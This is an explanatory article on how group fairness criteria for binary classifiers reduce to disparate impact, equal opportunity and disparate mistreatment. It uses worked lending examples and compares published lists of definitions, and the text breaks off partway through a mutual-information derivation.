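# Which group fairness criteria reduce to disparate impact, equal opportunity and disparate mistreatment when outcomes and predictions are binary

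## The binary case and the three core criteria

A group fairness criterion requires some statistic of a predictive model's results to be equal across groups of people, such as women and men. Machine learning researchers began proposing many such criteria in the 2010s, as lenders, employers and courts adopted models trained on past records. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) counted more than twenty notions of fairness from the previous few years alone. Legislation has not reduced their number. The EU's AI Act requires data to be examined for possible bias but, as *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out, does not specify how to measure it.

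Many of these definitions are the same condition under different names. The overlap is greatest in the binary case, where the true outcome and the prediction can each take only two values. Kingsman (2021), in *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms*, lists 23 definitions and holds that most of them reduce to three in this case: disparate impact, equal opportunity and disparate mistreatment. All three can be stated using four counts for each group, but it matters which counts are divided by which.

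### Four kinds of prediction

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loan applications. Each applicant has a true outcome, Y, which is 1 if the person would repay the loan and 0 if the person would default. The model predicts this outcome as Ŷ, which is also 1 or 0, and the bank lends to everyone with a prediction of 1. Each applicant also belongs to a group, A, defined by a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Credit models usually produce a score first. In *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021), for instance, the score is the estimated probability of repayment, and the bank accepts everyone above a cutoff. The binary criteria apply to the yes-or-no decision that results from the cutoff.

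With two possible outcomes and two possible predictions, every applicant falls into one of four cells.

| | Prediction: repays (Ŷ = 1) | Prediction: defaults (Ŷ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth: repays (Y = 1)** | True positive (TP): a good loan | False negative (FN): a good customer turned away |
| **Truth: defaults (Y = 0)** | False positive (FP): a bad loan | True negative (TN): a bad loan avoided |

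"Positive" and "negative" refer to the prediction, and "true" and "false" to whether it was right. Statisticians call the table a confusion matrix. Its layout varies. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) puts the true outcomes in the rows, as above, while Verma and Rubin put the predictions there, so it helps to check the row labels before copying a formula from one paper to another.

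In lending, part of the table is hard to fill. A false negative is a loan denied to someone who could have repaid it, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that acquiring this data may not be feasible. The bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't separate false negatives from true negatives. Calculating the criteria assumes the full table is known, which is a large assumption for a lender and a smaller one for a medical test that doctors later follow up.

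### The rates, with two groups worked through

Now let the bank's applicants come from two groups of 100 people each, with these results:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 16 |
| False negatives | 10 | 4 |
| False positives | 10 | 16 |
| True negatives | 40 | 64 |

In group 1, 50 people would repay (40 + 10), and in group 2, 20 would (16 + 4). The share of a group that would repay, which is its true positives plus its false negatives, is the base rate, p. It depends only on the applicants, while the other rates all depend on the model.

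| Rate | Formula | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| True negative rate | TN / (FP + TN) | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 50% |
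| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 20% | 50% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 80% | 94.1% |
| False omission rate | FN / (TN + FN) | 20% | 5.9% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 80% | 80% |
| Overall error rate | (FP + FN) / everyone | 20% | 20% |

The list has fewer distinct criteria than rows, because from the true positive rate down, the rows come in pairs that sum to one. If 80% of the people who would repay get a loan, the true positive rate is 80% and the false negative rate is 20%. Two groups with equal true positive rates therefore also have equal false negative rates. The same holds for false positive and true negative rates, for false discovery rate and positive predictive value (which many papers call precision), for false omission rate and negative predictive value, and for accuracy and overall error. Much of the extra vocabulary in fairness research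 comes from authors using different rates from the same pair.

The denominator needs care, because the false positive rate and the false discovery rate have the same numerator, the number of bad loans. In group 2 that number is 16. The false positive rate conditions on the true outcome, so it is 16 of the 80 people who would default, or 20%. The false discovery rate conditions on the prediction, so it is 16 of the 32 people who got a loan, or 50%.

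### Disparate impact

The term "disparate impact" comes from a US legal doctrine that grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required job applicants to pass intelligence tests and have high school diplomas. The company did not explicitly base its decisions on race, but these requirements affected racial groups unequally. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) gave computer scientists a formula for disparate impact based on the "80% rule", a rule of thumb of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this formula, a data set has disparate impact if the minority's selection rate is no more than 0.8 times the majority's.

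Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, worked with the general form, a "p%-rule" in which the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher must be at least p to 100. (This p is a threshold and has nothing to do with the base rate.) At 100% the rule becomes plain equality, and the group's 2017 paper uses that equality as the definition. A model is free of disparate impact if

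P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2).

The criterion requires each group to have the same chance of a positive prediction. The bank's model fails it, since 50% of one group and 32% of the other receive positive predictions. It would also fail the 80% rule, since 32/50 is 0.64.

The terminology can be confusing because the same term often names both a harm and the criterion that rules it out. When selection rates are equal across groups, Zafar and colleagues write that a classifier "does not suffer from" disparate impact, while Kingsman writes that a model "satisfies" disparate impact.

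Neither means the legal doctrine of disparate impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises this confusion at length. A case under the doctrine begins with a statistical comparison against a suitably chosen population and must link the disparity causally to the practice in question. For the statistical comparison, significance tests are better regarded than the 80% ratio. An employer can also defend an unequal result as a business necessity. So a model with unequal selection rates may be lawful, and satisfying the formula is not in itself a legal defence.

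The formula does not include the true outcome Y. Zafar and colleagues see this as a strength when the recorded outcomes can't be trusted, for instance when the "truth" in a hiring data set is the past judgement of biased managers. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, see it as a serious flaw for two reasons. First, a lender could approve qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other and still pass, as long as the percentages match. Second, a model that made no mistakes would fail whenever base rates differ. In the example above, a perfect model would lend to 50 people in group 1 and 20 in group 2, a wider gap than the imperfect model's.

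### Equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues proposed to compare only people with the same true outcome. Their stronger criterion, equalized odds, requires the prediction to be independent of the group once the true outcome is fixed. With binary variables that amounts to two equations, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates. Their weaker criterion keeps only the equation for true positives, and they called it equal opportunity:

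P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2).

They also explain equal opportunity with a loan example: people who pay back should "have an equal opportunity of getting the loan in the first place". The criterion sets no requirement for people who will default. The bank's model passes because 80% of the creditworthy applicants in each group get a loan (40 of 50, and 16 of 20). The criterion was designed so that a perfect model always passes. Greater accuracy makes it easier to meet, so fairness and accuracy align more often than they do under equal selection rates.

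Equal opportunity depends on the recorded outcomes Y. If those outcomes result from past discrimination, equal true positive rates perpetuate it. The true positive rate also includes false negatives in its denominator, so a lender who cannot observe them cannot compute the rate.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still measures fairness by equal selection rates, equalized odds and equal opportunity, and describes all three as standard.

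### Disparate mistreatment

Zafar and colleagues arrived at a similar idea at about the same time, based on error rates. A model shows disparate mistreatment if its error rate differs between groups. The criterion has five forms because an error rate can be computed in several ways. Each form requires the quantity on its line to be the same for both values of A.

- **Overall error rate:** P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A), the share of all predictions that are wrong.
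- **False positive rate:** P(Ŷ ≠ Y | Y = 0, A), the share of defaulters who get a loan.
- **False negative rate:** P(Ŷ ≠ Y | Y = 1, A), the share of good customers turned away.
- **False omission rate:** P(Ŷ ≠ Y | Ŷ = 0, A), the share of refusals that are mistakes.
- **False discovery rate:** P(Ŷ ≠ Y | Ŷ = 1, A), the share of loans that go bad.

The bank's model has the same overall error rate, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups, all 20%. Its false omission rates differ (20% against 5.9%), as do its false discovery rates (20% against 50%). Whether the model has disparate mistreatment therefore depends on which of these rates is compared, and authors disagree about which ones the term covers when no rate is specified.

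Equal opportunity is the same condition as the false negative form of disparate mistreatment, because a group's true positive and false negative rates sum to one.

For Zafar and colleagues, which error rate to equalize depends on the application. In pretrial risk assessment they would equalize false positive rates, on Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. In lending they would equalize false negative rates, so that the bank does not disproportionately reject deserving people from one group. Where a positive prediction leads to something expensive, such as medical treatment, the false discovery rate may be the one to equalize. Their training method handles only the overall error, false positive and false negative rates, and they left the other two for later work because the computation was harder.

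An invented example in the same paper shows how this criterion can detect unfairness that equal selection rates miss. Police decide whether to stop six pedestrians, three men and three women, on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Two of the men and two of the women have one. One of the fictitious classifiers stops two men and two women, so the selection rates are equal. It stops both armed men, but only one of the two armed women, along with the unarmed woman. It classifies all the men correctly but misclassifies two of the three women, so the women fare worse on all five forms of the criterion.

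Disparate treatment, the remaining notion in these papers, is the explicit use of group membership in a decision. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019) defines a model as free of disparate treatment if P(Ŷ | X, A) = P(Ŷ | X), where X is everything else the model has on the applicant. The counts in a four-cell table cannot be used to determine whether this condition holds. Disparate treatment matters for the reduction only because one definition in Kingsman's list, fairness through unawareness, reduces to it.

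### Why the bank's model both passes and fails

The model treats creditworthy applicants alike in both groups and treats defaulters alike in both groups. It still selects one group far more often. The reason is the mix of applicants. Anyone who gets a loan is either a repayer whom the model recognised or a defaulter whom it missed, so

selection rate = true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p).

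For group 1, that gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50. For group 2, it gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Only p differs between the groups. The false discovery rate also changes with p, because when most applicants would default, the 20% of defaulters who are approved make up a larger share of approved loans.

Verma and Rubin trained a logistic regression on the German Credit Dataset, which holds records of 1,000 loan applicants, and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. A positive prediction meant a good credit score. The true positive rate was 86% for both sexes, so the classifier passed equal opportunity. The selection rate was 81% for men and 75% for women, and the false positive rate was 70% for men and 55% for women. They counted both differences as failures. The second means that men with bad credit were more often predicted to have good credit. Precision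 was nearly the same, at 73% and 74%. They also treated accuracies of 68% and 71% as equal, which is a judgement call.

### Which outcome counts as positive

So far "positive" has meant repayment, but not all credit papers follow this convention. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* codes repayment as 1. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) does too, under the rule that class 1 is what individuals want, such as being hired or not defaulting, and class 0 is what organisations try to avoid. But in the credit example in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the positive class is people who default. Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity with "not defaulting on a loan" as the positive outcome, but elsewhere in the same paper they give "default on loan" as an example of Y. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, calls this inversion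 a frequent source of confusion.

Relabelling swaps true positives with true negatives and false positives with false negatives, but it doesn't change who gets a loan. If default is the positive class, a creditworthy person whom the bank turned away is a false positive rather than a false negative. The true positive rate therefore swaps with the true negative rate, the false positive rate with the false negative rate, and the false discovery rate with the false omission rate. In group 2 of the example, the false discovery rate drops from 50% to 5.9%.

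*Maximal Fairness* (2023) examines which criteria are preserved when the positive and negative labels are swapped. Equal selection rates becomes an equivalent condition, because groups with equal shares of acceptances also have equal shares of refusals. Equal overall accuracy is unaffected. Equalized odds is also preserved, because it contains both of the equations that the swap exchanges. Equal opportunity is not preserved, because after the swap its formula compares people who would default instead of people who would repay.

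Whether a classifier satisfies equal opportunity can depend on which class is called positive. The bank's model doesn't show this, because its rates are equal across groups for either choice. Verma and Rubin's classifier has a true positive rate of 86% for both men and women when good credit is the positive class, so it satisfies equal opportunity. When bad credit is the positive class, the true positive rate is the share of bad risks it correctly flags, which is 30% for men and 45% for women, so it fails. Two papers could therefore report opposite results for the same classifier and data, and both be right. Writing down what Y = 1 stands for in each paper before comparing them avoids this confusion.

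Papers occasionally use a familiar label for a different quantity. "Sensitivity" normally means the true positive rate, but Feldman and colleagues use it for the majority group's selection rate, because they treat membership of that group as the "positive" class, only for convenience of notation. If group 1 were the bank's majority group, its sensitivity would be 50% in their sense and 80% in most other papers.

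## How to reduce a named definition, step by step

Names are unreliable, so a reduction has to start from formulas. There are also many names, with more than 70 fairness metrics in IBM's Fairness 360 toolkit alone in 2022, according to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2023). The procedure compares one definition at a time with a core criterion.

1. Find the paper's formula and ignore the name.
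2. Check that the formula uses only Y, Ŷ and A.
3. Write it as a conditional probability that must be equal across groups.
4. Swap a rate for its complement where that helps.
5. Test whether the definition implies the core criterion, and whether the core criterion implies the definition.
6. Where a direction fails, write down a counterexample in whole numbers and record "relaxation" or "no equivalent".

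### Steps 1 and 2: the formula and its variables

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists six names for equal selection rates: statistical parity, demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives some of the same synonyms but warns that authors often use them to mean different things.

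One name can also have several meanings. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines "predictive equality" as equal false positive rates. *Maximal Fairness* cites that paper for the term but defines it as equal false omission rates. The bank's model from the previous section satisfies the 2017 definition but not the one in *Maximal Fairness*.

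Papers also use letters differently. R is the defendant's race in Chouldechova's formulas and the model's score in *Classification*. It helps to write a short key for each paper, listing its symbols for the true outcome, the prediction and the group, and the meaning of Y = 1.

The explanation next to a formula can be wrong. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, code a denied loan as decision 0 and a granted loan as decision 1. Their formulas are correct, but they illustrate the criterion for decision 0 with people who got loans and the criterion for decision 1 with people who did not.

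Some formulas contain a variable other than Y, Ŷ and A. Conditional statistical parity, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues define it, compares detention rates only among defendants who share certain "legitimate" risk factors, such as the same number of prior convictions. A four-cell table does not include prior convictions, so it cannot be used to check whether the condition holds. The extra variable causes this problem, not the conditioning itself. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, conditioning on Y instead gives equalized odds, which contains only Y, Ŷ and A.

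Ŷ can replace a score in the formula, because in the binary case the score has only two values. For example, "balance for the negative class" requires the average score of people with Y = 0 to be the same in every group. The average of a list of zeros and ones is the share of ones, so for a yes-or-no score this criterion becomes equal false positive rates, as Mitchell and colleagues show. The two criteria are equivalent only for yes-or-no predictions.

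### Steps 3 and 4: one standard form

The standard form has an event, a condition and a comparison between groups:

P(event | condition, A = 1) = P(event | condition, A = 2).

Equal opportunity and equal selection rates both use the event Ŷ = 1. Equal opportunity conditions on Y = 1 and the group, while equal selection rates condition only on the group.

Papers often define the same criterion in different ways. Corbett-Davies and colleagues require each group's false positive rate to equal the rate for the whole population. The population rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so every group matches it exactly when the groups match one another. *MIFair* (2026) uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It proves that zero mutual information between prediction and group is equivalent to equal selection rates, and that the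 same condition among people with Y = 1 is equivalent to equal opportunity.

A few definitions do not fit the form. Treatment equality, for example, compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives, which *Maximal Fairness* notes is not a probability. The definition is still an equation in the cells of the table, so steps 5 and 6 apply.

The complement rule lets the reader replace an event by its opposite:

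P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A) = 1 − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A).

These are the pairs of rates from the previous section, so equality of one gives equality of the other.

Only the event may change, while the condition must stay the same, because changing the condition changes which people the rate describes. The false positive rate is therefore not the complement of the true positive rate, since the first describes defaulters and the second describes repayers. In the bank example, the two add up to 100% (80% and 20%) only by coincidence.

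### Steps 5 and 6: both directions

Showing that two criteria are equivalent requires proving that each implies the other. Equalized odds implies equal opportunity because it requires equal true positive rates. The reverse does not hold. Verma and Rubin's credit classifier had equal true positive rates for men and women but different false positive rates, so it satisfied equal opportunity but not equalized odds. Equal opportunity is therefore a relaxation of equalized odds.

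A single pair of tables can refute an implication, but examples that agree with it cannot prove it, however many there are. Whole-number counts work best for refuting because anyone can check them by hand and they describe data that could occur. If neither the definition nor the criterion implies the other, the definition is neither equivalent to that criterion nor a relaxation of it. The entry should be "No equivalent" only after the other core criteria, and combinations of them, have failed as well.

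### Why three numbers per group are enough

Proofs are short because a group's table contains little information. Dividing each of its four counts by the group's size leaves every rate unchanged. The resulting shares add up to one, so three numbers determine all four. The base rate p, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f are a convenient choice.

| | Ŷ = 1 | Ŷ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
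| **Y = 1** | pt | p(1 − t) |
| **Y = 0** | (1 − p)f | (1 − p)(1 − f) |

Adding and dividing cells gives the other rates:

- Selection rate = pt + (1 − p)f
- Positive predictive value = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]
- Negative predictive value = (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t)]
- Overall error rate = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f

The selection rate formula is the one from the previous section. In group 2 of the bank example, where p is 0.2, t is 0.8 and f is 0.2, the positive predictive value is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, the negative predictive value is 0.64/0.68 = 0.941, and the overall error rate is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. All three match the rates calculated from the counts. Chouldechova uses the formula for positive predictive value (PPV) in a rearranged form:

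f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × t.

Two groups have six numbers between them, and every criterion that depends only on the tables becomes an equation in those six. For example:

- Equal opportunity: t₁ = t₂
- Equal selection rates: p₁t₁ + (1 − p₁)f₁ = p₂t₂ + (1 − p₂)f₂
- Equal positive predictive values, after cross-multiplying: p₁t₁(1 − p₂)f₂ = p₂t₂(1 − p₁)f₁

Two criteria are equivalent if their equations have the same solutions. *Classification* shows this using eight numbers, the four cells for each of two groups, but two of the eight only fix the group sizes.

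*FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) expresses most of the common group criteria as equations in the eight cells, treating group sizes and base rates as known. Most of these equations are linear. Those for equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates are quadratic because they multiply a cell from one group by a cell from the other. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that fairness constraints "reduce to scalar rate matching" in the binary case, unlike in problems with more classes.

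The base rate is needed as well as t and f. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, invented two parole tables that differ only in the base rate. A positive here means failure on parole. The women's table has 300 true positives, 200 false negatives, 200 false positives and 300 true negatives. The men's table has twice as many actual failures, with 600 true positives and 400 false negatives, and the other two counts are the same. The false negative and false positive rates are 40% in both tables. But from the women's table to the men's, the share of failure predictions that are wrong falls from 40% to 25%, the share of success predictions that are wrong rises from 40% to 57%, and the share of people predicted to succeed falls from 50% to 47%. So none of these three quantities depends on t and f alone, and equalizing any one of them is not equivalent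 to equalizing t, f or both.

The same trick is a quick way to build counterexamples. In a table whose rows are true outcomes and whose columns are predictions, multiplying every count in one row by the same number changes the base rate but doesn't change t or f. Doing this to a column instead keeps both predictive values the same and generally changes everything else.

According to Gursoy and Kakadiaris, any three of the positive predictive value, negative predictive value, true positive rate and true negative rate also determine the whole table except its size. Group 2, for example, has a positive predictive value of 50%, a negative predictive value of 94.1% and a true positive rate of 80%. If it has 16 true positives, it must have 16 false positives and 4 false negatives, and the negative predictive value then gives 64 true negatives. The claim can fail when a cell is empty. If a table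 has no false negatives, its true positive rate and negative predictive value are both 100%, however many true negatives it contains.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris propose equal confusion fairness, which requires each of the four cells to hold the same share of both groups, so p₁ = p₂, t₁ = t₂ and f₁ = f₂. A model that meets this criterion meets every criterion that depends only on the tables. But p is the applicants' base rate, which a model can't change, so no model can meet the criterion when base rates differ.

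The equivalences here assume that no denominator is zero. If a model approves nobody, for example, its positive predictive value is undefined, and whether it satisfies equality of that value is a matter of convention.

### Predictive parity, worked through

Chouldechova's paper is about scores that estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Her predictive parity is the condition

P(Y = 1 | S > s_HR, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S > s_HR, R = w),

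where S is the score, s_HR is the cutoff for "high risk", and R is race, Black (b) or white (w).

Step 1 is to set the name aside, because some authors use "predictive parity" for calibration, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention, whereas Chouldechova treats the two as separate criteria. The key for her paper also has to record that Y = 1 means reoffending, so a positive is an undesirable outcome.

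For step 2, the score enters the formula only through the question of whether it exceeds the cutoff. That is a yes-or-no prediction, so Ŷ = 1 can replace S > s_HR, and A can replace R. Nothing else is left in the formula. Step 3 then gives

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 2),

which is equality of positive predictive values. In step 4, the complement rule turns Y = 1 into Y = 0 and keeps the condition Ŷ = 1. The result is the share of positive predictions that are wrong, or the false discovery rate.

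Step 5 uses the fact that groups have equal positive predictive values if and only if they have equal false discovery rates. Predictive parity is therefore equivalent to the false discovery form of disparate mistreatment.

The definition does not reduce to equal opportunity. The bank's two groups both have true positive rates of 80%, but their positive predictive values are 80% and 50%, so equal opportunity does not imply equal positive predictive values. To test the converse, we can compare group 1 with an invented group 3.

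| | Group 1 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 8 |
| False negatives | 10 | 12 |
| False positives | 10 | 2 |
| True negatives | 40 | 78 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 40% |
| False omission rate | 20% | 13.3% |

Predictive parity holds and equal opportunity fails, so neither implies the other. A stronger criterion, which requires equal false discovery rates and equal false omission rates across groups, implies predictive parity. The last row of the table shows that predictive parity does not imply the stronger criterion, so predictive parity is a relaxation of it.

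The note about Y = 1 matters when the result is applied to lending. If Y = 1 means repayment, the closest counterpart to a harmless defendant flagged as high risk is a good customer denied a loan, so the rate to compare is the false omission rate.

### Two published lists

Kingsman took the 23 definitions from ten papers. Fourteen have a listed equivalent, and 13 of these, all but fairness through unawareness, reduce to the three core criteria. Another four are the reference notions themselves: disparate impact, equal opportunity, disparate mistreatment and disparate treatment. The remaining five have no equivalent listed. The paper gives no derivations, so readers would need to test the equivalences themselves. "Equality of opportunity" appears twice, from Kusner and colleagues (2017) and Koshiyama and colleagues (2021), with different equivalents.

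*Classification* ends with a "dictionary of criteria" that sorts its 19 entries differently, under three conditions. Each condition requires two variables to be statistically independent. For a binary prediction, the conditions are as follows.

- **Independence:** Ŷ is independent of A. Selection rates are equal.
- **Separation:** Ŷ is independent of A among people with the same Y. True positive rates are equal, and so are false positive rates. This is equalized odds.
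- **Sufficiency:** Y is independent of A among people with the same Ŷ. Positive predictive values are equal, and so are negative predictive values. Once the prediction is known, group membership adds nothing to what one can say about the outcome.

The dictionary lists five entries under independence, nine under separation and five under sufficiency. It marks eight as equivalent to their condition and eleven as relaxations of it. Some of the 19 come from educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s. The terms "conditional procedure accuracy" and "conditional use accuracy" are from Berk and colleagues, who chose "use" because people who use a risk assessment know the prediction but not the outcome.

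The table below shows the two lists side by side as published, including entries that may be wrong. Its rows split separation into its two equations, although the dictionary does not.

| Condition in binary data | Kingsman's table | Dictionary of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Disparate impact ("80% rule"), statistical parity, demographic parity, equal accuracy, equality of outcome | Independence, group fairness, demographic parity |
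| Equal true positive rates | ε-fair, equality of opportunity (Kusner) | Equal opportunity, balance for the positive class |
| Equal false positive rates | Predictive equality | Predictive equality, balance for the negative class |
| Equal true positive and false positive rates | Equalized odds, error rate balance, equality of opportunity (Koshiyama) | Equalized odds, conditional procedure accuracy, avoiding disparate mistreatment |
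| Equal false discovery rates | Predictive parity | Predictive parity |
| Equal false discovery and false omission rates | Calibration | Conditional use accuracy, calibration within groups |
| Disparate treatment | Fairness through unawareness | None |
| No equivalent given (Kingsman) or another relaxation (dictionary) | ε-fairness, conditional statistical parity, ε-general fair, ε-loss general fair, individual fairness | Conditional statistical parity, equalized correlations, Cleary model, Darlington's criteria (three entries) |

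When outcomes and predictions are binary, independence is the absence of disparate impact. Separation combines equal opportunity with equal false positive rates across groups, which is the absence of one form of disparate mistreatment. Sufficiency combines the absence of two other forms, by requiring equal false discovery rates and equal false omission rates.

The overall error form has no counterpart in the dictionary. Suppose one group has 45 true positives, 5 false negatives, 10 false positives and 40 true negatives, and another has 18, 2, 16 and 64. Both have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%, so separation holds, but the overall error rates are 15% and 18%. (Kingsman files equal accuracy under disparate impact, which the procedure does not bear out, since accuracy depends on Y and the selection rate does not.)

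Kingsman's table is better than the dictionary for finding which rate a paper equalized, because it has different entries for predictive equality and equal opportunity. The dictionary marks both as relaxations of separation, although a model can satisfy either without the other. The table is worse at showing when two definitions are equivalent. It gives equalized odds as equal opportunity plus the false positive form of disparate mistreatment, and error rate balance as the false positive form plus the false negative form. A reader needs the complement rule to see that these are the same condition. A blank in the table could mean that the definition is a relaxation, that it uses other variables, or that Kingsman found no match.

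The dictionary makes the differences of principle easier to see. Mitchell and colleagues associate separation with the people being judged, who can ask to be treated like others with the same outcome. They associate sufficiency with the decision-maker, who knows only the prediction. Kingsman's table puts both under disparate mistreatment, as Zafar and colleagues did when they introduced the term. *Fairmetrics* (2025), which describes a software package for evaluating group fairness, still presents the three conditions as the main classification. Grazioso and colleagues write that choosing among them "means choosing among different conceptions of equality".

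The dictionary's label "relaxation" covers several kinds of relationship. *Classification* says only that it matches each definition to its "closest relative". For example, equal opportunity drops one of separation's two equations, while conditional statistical parity adds a variable and does not follow from independence.

The dictionary also covers scores with many values, and some of the relaxations it lists become equivalent to the criteria they relax in the binary case. Darlington's fourth criterion (1971) requires zero correlation between score and group. This is weaker than independence for a score with many values, because two groups can have the same average score but different spreads. With a binary prediction and two groups, zero correlation means equal selection rates, which is equivalent to independence.

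## Definitions that reduce to disparate impact

Of the five definitions that Kingsman lists as equivalent to disparate impact, three reduce to it: statistical parity, demographic parity and equality of outcome. The other two do not, because the 80% rule is only a relaxation of disparate impact and equal accuracy belongs with the definitions based on error rates. Group fairness, equal acceptance rate and independence, which are names used in other papers, also reduce to disparate impact.

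### Six names for one equation

Chouldechova defines statistical parity for risk scores. The share of defendants whose score exceeds the high-risk cutoff must be the same for Black and white defendants. As with her predictive parity, Ŷ = 1 can replace S > s_HR, which gives

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2).

This criterion is the absence of disparate impact. A positive prediction is unfavorable in her setting, but swapping the labels does not change whether the criterion holds.

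Kusner and colleagues define demographic parity as P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1), which must hold for every value of Ŷ. When Ŷ is binary, its two probabilities sum to 1 within each group, so equality for Ŷ = 1 implies equality for Ŷ = 0. The definition therefore reduces to P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equal acceptance rate is the same equation when Ŷ = 1 means acceptance, as in lending or hiring. "Group fairness" reduces to disparate impact only when it is another name for statistical parity, which is how *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) uses it. Grazioso and colleagues use the term for any requirement that some statistic be equal across groups, which is too general to reduce to any one criterion.

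Independence means that the share of people in each combination of prediction and group is the product of the separate shares:

P(Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ) × P(A = a).

Dividing both sides by P(A = a) gives P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ). Every group's selection rate then equals the overall rate, so all groups have the same rate. Conversely, if all groups have the same selection rate, the overall rate equals it too, and multiplying both sides by P(A = a) recovers the original equation.

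Equality of outcome comes from *Towards algorithm auditing*, by Koshiyama and colleagues, where the explanation differs from the formula. The paper describes it as equal scores across groups "if ability across groups is equal". Its formula is the statistical parity difference, one group's selection rate minus the other's, with no condition on ability. If ability means the true outcome, the explanation doesn't apply to the bank in the running example, because its two groups repay at different rates. The formula does apply, and the bank fails it because 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18. The procedure uses the formula, and a difference of zero means equal selection rates. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) also connects equality of outcomes with statistical parity.

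A definition called statistical or demographic parity may not require equal selection rates. *Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing models, calls equal selection rates "parity on impact" and treats statistical or demographic parity as a separate criterion. A definition that required equal numbers of acceptances from each group, for example, would match equal selection rates only if the groups were the same size. If a bank had 100 applicants from one group and 50 from the other, 20 loans to each group would mean selection rates of 20% and 40%.

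### Averages, covariance and mutual information

Some papers define the criterion as equal average predictions across groups, zero covariance between prediction and group, or zero mutual information between them. For binary predictions and two groups, each of these is equivalent to equal selection rates.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the selection rates of groups 1 and 2, and let q be the share of applicants in group 2. Both groups have members, so 0 < q < 1.

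When predictions are coded as 0 and 1, the average prediction in each group is its selection rate, s₁ in group 1 and s₂ in group 2. Kingsman codes predictions as −1 and 1 instead, which makes the averages 2s₁ − 1 and 2s₂ − 1. These are equal exactly when s₁ = s₂.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Write G = A − 1, so that G is 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a covariance, so

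Cov(A, Ŷ) = E[GŶ] − E[G] × E[Ŷ]
= qs₂ − q[(1 − q)s₁ + qs₂]
= q(1 − q)(s₂ − s₁).

Since q(1 − q) is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when the selection rates are equal. The bank has q = 0.5, so the covariance is 0.25 × (0.32 − 0.50) = −0.045. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it is zero in the same cases, unless the bank accepts everyone or no one. The selection rates are then equal, but the correlation is undefined because the prediction's standard deviation is zero.

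Mutual information compares the actual share in each combination of group and prediction with the share that independence would produce:

I(A; Ŷ) = Σ P(a, ŷ) log [P(a, ŷ) / (P(a)P(ŷ))].

If selection rates are equal, every ratio in the sum is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total. The other direction uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, in which the two sides are equal only at x = 1. Setting x = P(a)P(ŷ)/P(a, ŷ) and adding up over the combinations that occur gives

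−I(A; Ŷ) ≤ Σ [P(a)P(ŷ) − P(a, ŷ)] ≤ 0.

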